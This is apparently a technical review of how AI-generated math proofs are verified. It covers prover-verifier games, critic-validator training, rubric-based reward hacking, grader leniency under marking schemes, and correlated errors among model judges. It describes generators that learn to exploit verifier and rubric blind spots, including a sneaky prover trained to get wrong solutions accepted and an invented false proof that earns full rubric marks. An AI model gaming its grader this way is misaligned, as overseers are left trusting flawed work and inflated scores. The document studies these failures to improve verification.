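
However, the experts assessed only the highest-scoring proofs, so their marks don't show how many wrong candidates passed. The contests were also already public when DeepSeek published its results. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts graded its proofs using the benchmark's guidelines, while the benchmark's developers scored the other systems, so small differences in scores could come from the graders.

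### Prover-verifier games

Known answers are another way to keep outside evidence in the training. In a prover-verifier game, one model deliberately looks for the verifier's mistakes, and those mistakes are identified using an answer key. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues developed this method at OpenAI from a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. They wanted to make solutions easier to check.

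The generator, called the prover, has a helpful role, in which it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky role, in which it tries to get wrong solutions accepted. The verifier is usually much smaller than the prover. All the problems are grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, so a program can check whether each solution ends with the right number.

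Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier learns to minimize

½ × E_helpful[loss(v, c)] + ½ × E_sneaky[loss(v, c)]

where the loss is lowest when v equals c. The prover is rewarded for a solution that fits its role, and the reward increases with v. In an idealized version, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can produce any solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game exists exactly when the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no wrong solution fools the verifier.

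Real training only approximates this. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then train the prover against it. When the sneaky prover finds a weakness in the verifier, the researchers use the answer key to label its solutions wrong, and the next verifier learns from them. DeepSeek's automatic labeling would have marked such solutions correct if the verifier missed the error in every analysis.

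Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers with separately trained attackers and found that they became harder to fool over successive rounds. After the initial round, no attacker fooled a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, while verifiers one-thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable until round 4. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier to judge for people with only 45 seconds to read each one.

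A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poor training settings may also explain the result. This raises concern about DeepSeek's design, where the generator starts as a copy of the verifier.

The game also made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the prover in two. A solver first trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solver's solutions, either faithfully, keeping the answer, or sneakily, arguing for a wrong one. The verifier again learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

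The faithful translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases. The combined system got 56.9% of the problems right, almost matching the solver's 57.0%. In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, the prover got only 22.3% right. But the new method depends even more on known answers. It uses them to compute the solver's reward, set the verifier's labels, and determine which answer the sneaky translator should avoid. It also uses them to reverse the faithful translator's reward for persuasiveness when the solver is wrong.

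Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation contains nearly the same steps but gives 126. The answer key labels the first correct and the second wrong, although neither includes the final step of adding 42 and 126.

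This weakness matters much more for proofs. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained a verifier on 31,701 geometry solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. For each of 195 hard problems, they took one of the verifier's highest-scoring solutions with the correct answer and had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning without telling it whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 found the reasoning supported in 12 cases, refuted it in 181, and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers checked 20 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. In this sample, a correct answer was very poor evidence of a valid derivation, though the solutions came from a small model and stronger generators may do better.

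### A critic with an outside validator

In another method, a model proposes a specific fault and an outside tool checks whether it is real. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this method to biographies and computer programs. A critic reads the generator's output and picks out one probable failure, such as a false date or an input that a program would mishandle. A validator then checks the date against Wikipedia or runs the program on that input. If the failure is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

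Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a for task s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. The objective is

max over generators, min over critics: E[R(s, a, c)]

An output is correct only if it passes every check. A perfect critic would find a failed check whenever there was one, and the validator would have to run only that check. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this system gives a critic no reward for missing an error, but the generator still gets full reward for the flawed output.

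Training raised the share of correct facts in an eight-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7%, with nearly six times as many calls to the validator. FactScore served as the validator and also scored the results, so any systematic error it makes would affect both the training and the final figures. Standard programming tests are a more independent measure, but the gains there were smaller. One model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, while the best competing method reached 55.9.

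Wu and colleagues also replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and a four-billion-parameter model's share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after. Without reliable outside evidence, training the generator and critic against each other did not improve the model's accuracy.

With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the generator's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning. But the generator reached that share partly by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. A critic can therefore become less useful as the generator changes, even when every claim it makes gets an outside check.

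Applying this method to prose proofs would require a validator that can check whether a claimed gap is real. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does this, but it is also a learned model, so its errors can affect the training.

### From easier problems to harder ones

Outside labels are easiest to get for problems with known answers or proofs that experts can check quickly. A verifier trained on them can help with harder problems if it has learned to recognize faults that occur in both. DeepSeek's contest results suggest that this can work within olympiad mathematics, since the verifier's strictest verdicts remained reliable after two iterations without new human labels.

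*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers another reason for optimism. Three models solved difficult problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps they judged correctly, according to human annotators, was higher than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that called every step correct would make the two shares equal. On the problems where the models cleared it, they flagged more bad steps than good ones, but they may still have missed most of the bad steps.

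A verifier can also become less reliable on harder problems without changing. Suppose it misses 5% of algebraic slips and 70% of false lemmas. If slips account for 90% of the wrong proofs on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, and false lemmas account for the rest, it accepts 11.5% of the wrong proofs on easy problems and 44% on hard ones. A generator trained on its scores would produce even more false lemmas.

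The false-accept rate can be high in advanced mathematics. On the undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs from Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but 62% of the invalid ones. Kirchner and colleagues tested their method on only one set of grade-school problems, and they acknowledge that it would have to rely on generalization wherever answers are unavailable.

Formal proof checkers can supply more outside labels without more expert time. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 prose proofs. On four of five benchmarks, verifiers trained on these labels outperformed ones trained on an older set of human step labels. But the researchers did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language-model judge, so the better results may come from the proofs rather than from Lean's labels. All the wrong examples were Claude's mistakes,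 so they may not cover the mistakes of other generators.

Outside labels on easier problems therefore make a verifier a better guide to harder ones, but they don't justify treating its verdicts on the harder ones as ground truth. That would require outside labels for some of the hard proofs it accepts. In the previous section's digit-replacement experiment, true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers were enough to correct the training. DeepSeek's labeling procedure instead sends experts only unresolved cases, if it sends any. If a proof has a fault that none of the analyses finds, it gets a 1 and never reaches the experts, so their time would be better spent on a random sample of the proofs labeled 1.

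## Can a rubric mislead even when it is applied correctly?

The experts who scored proofs for DeepSeek used a rubric, and most models that grade proofs use one too. A grader can follow its rubric exactly and still pass a wrong proof, because the rubric may leave out something a correct proof must have.

Write C for the correctness of a proof, V for the verifier's score, and S for the score that a perfect application of the rubric would give. Then

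V − C = (V − S) + (S − C)

The first bracket, V − S, is verifier error, such as giving credit for a step that the rubric requires but the proof lacks. The second, S − C, is rubric error, which arises when the rubric omits something important or gives it the wrong weight. A better verifier brings V closer to S but does not change S − C.

Suppose the training reward accepts 100 wrong proofs, 60 because the grader misapplied the rubric and 40 because they satisfy it. A verifier that applies the same rubric without error rejects the 60 but passes the 40. If the developer then trains against this verifier, the generator can still learn to write more proofs like the 40, and rechecking them with the same rubric will catch none of them.

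### A weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of error on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and the training reward is

R = [Σ w × g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

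An answer earns credit for including desirable content and for avoiding listed faults. If it meets criteria worth 6 and 3, misses one worth 5, and avoids a fault worth −2, it earns 11 of 16 possible points, a reward of about 0.69. In the main experiments all the weights were positive, so prohibitions took the form of criteria such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

The researchers trained the same small generator, Qwen2.5-7B, four times, using a weak and a strong verifier in both medicine and science. They compared the verifiers with a reference panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained generator's answers, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel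 was not used in training, and it scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between its scores and a verifier's comes from how they applied the rubric.

To track this gap, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they found the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

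exploitation rate = Σ w × N × J / Σ w × N

Here N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and J is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it.

| Field | Verifier | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier's starting rates are surprisingly high for a grader that agreed with the panel on about 80% of criteria. That figure covers all criteria, and the verifier was less reliable on the ones it credited. In medicine, the untrained generator's answers met only about a quarter of all criteria, and the verifier wrongly credited another 10%. Roughly one in three of its credits was therefore wrong before training began.

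Some of the later rise may come from the measure itself. As a generator stops improving, it earns fewer genuine new credits, while borderline criteria still switch between pass and fail from one checkpoint to the next. The rate can then rise even if the verifier is no easier to fool. But other evidence also points to real damage. In the weak medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, this generator's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of the gain (the paper gives 25%). The generator trained with the strong verifier had reached 0.316 by then.

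With larger generators, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weak verifier again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The strong verifier's remaining errors are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the exploitation rates a lower bound, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. But when they compared the models with human experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, did about as well as the panel members. They all scored around 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, while the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. The panel is therefore a reasonable check on the weak verifier, but it may have wrongly rejected some of the strong verifier's credits.

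### The same kinds of mistake

The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three main types. The proof examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Share | What the verifier does | A similar mistake on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | Credits an "if and only if" when the proof shows one direction |
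| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Fills in something the answer never states | Credits a bound that the proof says "can be shown" |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or a mention of the topic | Credits a theorem that needs a condition the proof lacks |

The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and these proportions barely changed during training or between fields. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics, rather than quirks of one model. If so, a stronger verifier makes fewer errors but still makes all three types, and a generator can still benefit from them.

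The two verifiers could still err on different answers, for example by overlooking missing parts of compound criteria in different places. The method may also explain some of the similarity. GPT-5.4 summarized each failure in one sentence that left out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the summaries into broad categories, which would tend to make any two verifiers look more alike.

### Judges with and without the rubric

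In the second part of the experiment, the researchers looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. They compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the generator from the medical run with the strong verifier. The same three panel models judged each pair of answers, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

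| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. The rubrics are a more likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the generator satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

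An expert writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. So adding another plausible statement may help a generator meet another criterion, usually with little risk of a penalty.

But the judges without the rubric were not neutral. Their instructions asked for a conciseness score and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same fraction of its claims was wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the fraction of claims that were false was no higher. Without clinicians' verdicts on the same pairs, it's hard to say how much worse the trained generator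 was.

This defense is much weaker for proofs. A false claim in the main argument can invalidate a proof no matter how many of its other claims are true, so a rubric that rewards required steps without penalizing false claims would be more dangerous here.

The disagreement also appeared in the other three runs. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. On HealthBench, where about 76% of the rubric weight rewards inclusion and 22% concerns errors and other faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This smaller drop fits the explanation based on the rubrics, but the researchers did not test that explanation directly by retraining the generator with rebalanced rubrics.

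### A warning sign from the generator itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no second grader. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the generator's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how probable the generator found those same answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

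Δ = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it]

It is normally negative, because the answers are less probable without the rubric that prompted them. A value closer to zero means the generator has learned to write more of what it would write with the rubric, even when it isn't given the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). The gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, even when the panel's score had already declined. So a developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training against a weak verifier, at least in runs like these.

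The method depends on the generator being able to satisfy the rubric when it sees it. In medicine, the panel scored the original model's answers 0.25 when it wrote them without the rubric and 0.75 when it wrote them with it. A proof rubric may help much less, because telling a model to show that a sequence is bounded doesn't tell it how. The answers it writes with the rubric may then be no better as targets than those it writes without it.

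The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures how closely the generator follows that rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap continued to improve through the last checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric. The gap also doesn't show whether any particular answer is correct.

### How QED-Nano's developers chose a grader

Rubrics for proofs can have the same two kinds of fault. The training reward for QED-Nano came from GPT-OSS-20B, which applied Gemini's seven-point rubrics. Qu and colleagues chose this grader by comparing scores within each problem. For a given attempt, let r be the candidate grader's score and r̄ its average over all attempts at the problem. Let r* and r̄* be the same quantities for a reference grader. The candidate's error is

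average of |(r − r̄) − (r* − r̄*)|

They first tried five grading prompts on 438 solutions with human marks. A strict prompt that emphasizes the rubric had the lowest error, 1.21 points, compared with 1.56 for a simple prompt. They then compared models on attempts at 60 training problems, with Gemini's scores as the reference. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16, so they chose the faster 20B model. Adding a reference solution slightly increased the error.

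This is a sensible way to choose a training reward, since the algorithm uses only differences between attempts at the same problem. But it misses some false accepts. If the reference gives four wrong proofs of a problem 0 each and the candidate gives them 7 each, the candidate's error is zero. Those scores would do no harm in training, but a results table would count the four wrong proofs as correct.

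The model comparison also could not reveal faults in the rubrics, because Gemini wrote them and then used them to produce the reference scores. It tested only whether GPT-OSS applied a rubric the same way Gemini did.

The benchmark results offer some evidence on whether QED-Nano got better at mathematics or only at satisfying its rubrics. Reinforcement learning raised its score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on IMO-ProofBench only from 39.5% to 40.0%. The training rubrics and the grading prompt followed ProofBench's methods, so part of the larger gain could come from fitting that style of grading. But QED-Nano's score also rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on IMO-AnswerBench, where the problems have final answers that can be checked, and a better fit to the rubrics alone is unlikely to explain that gain.

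### Full marks for a false argument

One of the rubrics that Qu and colleagues published is for a counting problem. Path A goes from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and path B from (2, 0) to (6, 4), each in unit steps up or to the right. How many pairs of paths have no point in common? Here is an invented solution:

> There are 70 × 70 = 4900 pairs. If A and B meet, swapping the parts after their first common point gives a path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and a path from (2, 0) to (4, 4). Every pair with these new endpoints must meet, because two such paths that pass through the same columns always share a point. Swapping again therefore recovers the original pair, so 210 × 15 = 3150 pairs meet. The answer is 4900 − 3150 = 1750.

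The answer is correct, but the reason in the fourth sentence is false. A and B both pass through columns 2, 3 and 4. If the claim were true, every original pair would meet and the answer would be 0, so the solution contradicts itself.

| What the rubric asks for | Points | What the solution does |
|---|---|---|
| The total number of pairs, 4900 | 1 | Gives it |
| The strategy of swapping the paths' tails | 2 | Describes it |
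| The new endpoints | 1 | Gives them |
| A justification, which "notes" that every new pair must intersect | 1 | Notes it, with a false reason |
| The number of intersecting pairs, 3150 | 1 | Gives it |
| The final answer, 1750 | 1 | Gives it |

The total is 7 out of 7. None of the listed deductions applies, because they cover arithmetic errors, wrong endpoints, and a formula with no justification at all.

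The claim that every new pair meets is true, but for a different reason. At column 2, the path from (0, 0) is level with or above the start of the other path. At column 4, it is level with or below the other path's end. So it must cross the other path, and paths made of unit steps can't cross without sharing a point. The rubric doesn't require this argument, and even allows a solution to name a standard lemma instead.

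A strict grader might withhold the fourth point because the line begins with "Justifies", but the solution would still get 6. QED-Nano's grading prompt puts mathematical validity above the rubric, so a capable grader could deduct more. But it would have to detect the false claim by doing its own mathematics and set a penalty that the rubric doesn't specify.

The same rubric can be unfair to a correct solution. Someone could directly count the pairs that never meet, using a recursion over the grid, and skip most of the listed steps. Under the strict prompt, the grader must give credit for equivalent steps in other methods, but must also "auto-penalize" any omitted rubric step. A grader that follows the second instruction may reject a valid proof for using a different method.

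### When the rubric makes a grader more lenient

Ospanov and colleagues tested how grading materials affect a model's scores, using their 48 marked solutions to problems from the 2025 USAMO. The grader received either the problem and proof alone, called blind grading, or also a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table uses each grader's most frequent score over 16 attempts. Agreement is a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human marks and larger disagreements count more. Bias is the average of the model's score minus the human mark, in points, so a positive value means the model overrated the solutions.

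| Grader | Agreement, blind | Agreement, with scheme | Bias, blind | Bias, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |

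The materials raised the average score given by 12 of the 13 model configurations tested with and without them, all except Gemini 3 Pro. This clearly improved DeepSeek-V3.2's grading, which was too harsh without the materials, but made Qwen3-8B's grading much worse because it was already too generous.

In one published case, a solution to Problem 6 defined the wrong graph at the start and received a human mark of 0. Grading blind, GPT-5-mini flagged the later steps as dependent on this mistake and gave an average of 0.75. With the marking scheme, it again flagged the definition as wrong but awarded points for using Hall's theorem and reducing the problem, and its average rose to 5.62. On Problem 3, the same model described an inequality as "asserted without clear derivation" when grading blind, but as "clear and valid" when grading with the scheme. The human mark was 1, and the model gave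 7 in all 16 attempts with the scheme.

Ospanov and colleagues argue that a scheme splits one judgment of the whole proof into separate questions about its parts. A weaker grader answers each question by looking for the expected theorem or phrase, and doesn't carry an early error forward. They present this as a problem of small models, but Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, gave another Problem 6 solution full marks in every attempt when it deserved 0. Its blind average was 0.69.

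The grader misapplies a line of the rubric when it gives credit for applying Hall's theorem to a graph it has already rejected. But the rubric is partly at fault too, because a scheme that only adds up points leaves the grader to work out which steps depend on which. Explicit deductions for errors that undermine the rest of the proof would make this easier, and the 2026 USAMO marking schemes include some.

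Repeated grading doesn't fix the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and its majority vote was no better than a single attempt. Results improved when the same model, using the same scheme, defended each possible score from 0 to 7 and then judged how fair each defense was. Agreement rose from about 0.45 to 0.63, and the bias fell from +1.38 to +0.34. Much of Gemini's leniency therefore came from how it applied the scheme, although the method also settles ties in favor of the lower score. This leniency is also a concern for the reference scores used by Qu and colleagues, who treated Gemini's scores as ground truth after finding them consistent with human judgment.

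### Why developers keep using rubrics

The USAMO experiment is probably a hard test for rubrics. The errors were planted in otherwise correct reference solutions, so the text still closely matches what the marking schemes describe. The graders also received the reference solution and the marking scheme together, so the results don't separate the effect of the scheme from that of the solution.

On ProofBench, where the errors are a model's own, the same materials helped even a small grader. They raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with experts from 0.47 to 0.70 and reduced its bias from +1.98 to +1.11. On the USAMO solutions, its agreement was close to zero with or without them. ProofBench is the more realistic test for a verifier early in a training run. Later, the generator may learn to write proofs that resemble the ones with planted errors, with all the expected steps and a flaw among them.

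Blind grading isn't a safe alternative either, because no model exceeded 0.53 in agreement without the materials, even with repeated grading. MiniMax's M3 reward combined judges that used rubrics with judges that didn't.

Rubrics also let readers see where a score came from. GPT-5-mini's line-by-line report contains the contradiction about Hall's theorem, so a human reader can find it in a minute, whereas a bare score of 5 would hide it. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify types of mistake only because the verifier and the panel explained their verdict on each criterion.

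A developer can repair a fault in a rubric once someone has found it. For the path problem, the rubric would only need to require a valid reason why the new pairs must meet. But to find the omission, someone has to check some of the perfect-scoring proofs without relying on the rubric.

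## Do other checkpoints and other models judge independently?

People are slow at rechecking proofs, so developers usually get a second opinion from another model, such as a checkpoint related to the first judge or another company's model. NVIDIA's IMO system provides evidence on both. Moshkov and colleagues had three related checkpoints and a jury of outside models judge the same 300 proofs. Official graders marked the six proofs the system submitted to the contest.

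### Three checkpoints of one model

All three checkpoints are versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. The GA ("general availability") checkpoint is the released model. NVIDIA trained the other two from it separately.

The SFT checkpoint came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The 414,890 examples covered 15,818 problems. More than half, 236,360, were judgments of proofs, and another 52,016 assessed how reliable such judgments were. The rest were proofs and revisions.

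NVIDIA trained the RL checkpoint with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that a DeepSeek model judged Nemotron to have solved in one to three of four attempts. NVIDIA took the reward from DeepSeekMath-V2 but dropped the self-assessment part, so a properly formatted proof received the judge's score. NVIDIA meant this training to improve the model's proof writing, but also used the resulting checkpoint as a judge.

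At the IMO, all three checkpoints wrote proofs, but only RL and SFT verified them during the search. Each of the two judged every proof eight times, and a proof needed full marks in all 16 judgments. Each verifier was therefore judging its own proofs as well as those of the other two checkpoints.

### The audit of 300 proofs

The audited proofs came from a trial run on 30 development problems. They included all 25 proofs that the 16-judgment rule had accepted and 275 others chosen to cover a range of scores. The jury was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and a proof counted as correct if the jury gave it 7 out of 7.

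The percentages below are from the audit. The counts in the last column assume 123 correct and 177 wrong proofs, a split consistent with those percentages.

| Checkpoints | Full marks required | False accepts | False rejects | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 of 151 |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 of 66 |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 of 46 |
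| GA and SFT | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% | 30 of 36 |
| RL and SFT (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 of 25 |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 21 of 23 |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 of 80 |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 of 130 |

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model stricter more than it improved its judgment. The RL checkpoint accepts far fewer wrong proofs than GA, but also far fewer correct ones. As a result, 67% of the proofs it accepts are correct, only slightly more than GA's 63%. The figure for the SFT checkpoint, which learned from hundreds of thousands of judgments, is 83%.

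The audit also shows that once SFT has accepted a proof, RL's acceptance adds information and GA's adds almost none. SFT accepts 38 correct proofs and 8 wrong ones. RL accepts 23 of those 38 (61%) but only 2 of the 8 (25%), so it is 2.4 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one. Requiring RL's acceptance as well raises the share of correct proofs from 83% to 92%. GA accepts 30 of the 38 (79%) and 6 of the 8 (75%), so the share stays at about 83%, even though GA's acceptance is quite informative over the whole audit set.

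So a sibling checkpoint can supply real evidence, at least when it is strict in different places. But the estimate comes from only eight proofs that SFT wrongly accepted, six of which RL rejected. Even if those eight are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of SFT's false accepts that RL rejects runs from about 35% to 97%. Some of the six rejections may also be due to judging the proofs again rather than to using a different checkpoint. The audit didn't test whether eight more judgments from SFT itself might have caught a few of the same proofs.

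The rule rejects four in five correct proofs, but this did little harm to the search, which still accepted a proof for 25 of the 30 problems. The panel's low false-accept rate depends on requiring full marks from all 16 judgments. If 14 were enough, false accepts would rise from 2 to 30, because 28 wrong proofs received full marks from all but one or two judgments. A majority vote would pass at least 45 of the 177 wrong proofs.

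Two flawed proofs received full marks in all 24 judgments. The jury gave one of them 6 points because of a small formal error in its quantifiers (terms such as "for all" and "there exists"). It gave 0 to the other, which wrongly assumes that rearranging columns leaves the problem unchanged. An explicit counterexample disproves that proof's claimed optimum. MiniMax's M3 made a similar mistake on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, so models from different companies can accept the same bad step.

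No voting rule for these three checkpoints can reject the two proofs and keep all 23 correct ones. More votes from the same checkpoints would probably not help either. If each judgment is an independent draw with the same chance of giving full marks, then getting full marks 24 times out of 24 means that chance is at least 88%, with 95% confidence.

### The contest, and the jury as ground truth

At the IMO, the search accepted proofs of Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and all four earned full marks from the official graders, so the strict rule made no false accepts. The search accepted nothing on Problems 3 and 6 before the contest ended. NVIDIA submitted its best candidates for those two problems, and they earned one point each.

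The system's verifier and the outside jury both gave too much partial credit. Their totals of about 32 points include 28 for the four complete proofs, so each must have given the other two proofs about 4 points combined, twice what the graders awarded. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot shared by model-based verifiers. If so, it was a mild one here, since both scored the two proofs as far from complete. The models also worked without the official marking schemes, which set the value of partial progress, so they may simply have applied a more generous standard.

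The verifier's estimate stayed close to the jury's throughout the run, even at the end, when both were too high. This weakens another of the paper's arguments, that the closeness is a sign that the verifier is a reliable stand-in for independent evaluation.

The verifier was more successful at ranking. NVIDIA let the search continue past the end of the contest, and after more than eight hours it found a new proof of Problem 6 that the verifier scored higher than the submitted one. Human mathematicians, also without the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points.

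The jury that overestimated the contest total also supplied the ground truth for the audit. It used the same judging prompt as the panel that chose NVIDIA's final submissions, which is another possible source of shared error. Two of its members, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs in the advanced mathematics tests described earlier. To guard against accepting invalid proofs, the jury takes the lowest of its three scores, after a second round of grading if the first scores differ by more than two points.

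Errors by the jury could make the panel look better or worse than it is. The panel looks better when the jury shares its errors. For example, if the jury wrongly gave 7 points to three of the 23 accepted proofs it considered correct, the submitted panel would have passed 5 of 180 wrong proofs, or 2.8% instead of 1.1%, and only 20 of its 25 accepted proofs would be correct. The panel looks worse when only the jury errs. If the jury wrongly gave 7 points to proofs that the panel had rejected, some of the panel's apparent false rejects were correct decisions.

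### Three measurements of shared error

Studies of other tasks give very different impressions of how similar models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

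They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A reward based on such a judge would therefore penalize a generator for surpassing it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Labels from 100 human annotators per item provided the correct answers. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their vote is worth about as much as

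k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

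By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found little overlap between the errors of leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether research reports and records of coding work met individual rubric criteria, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

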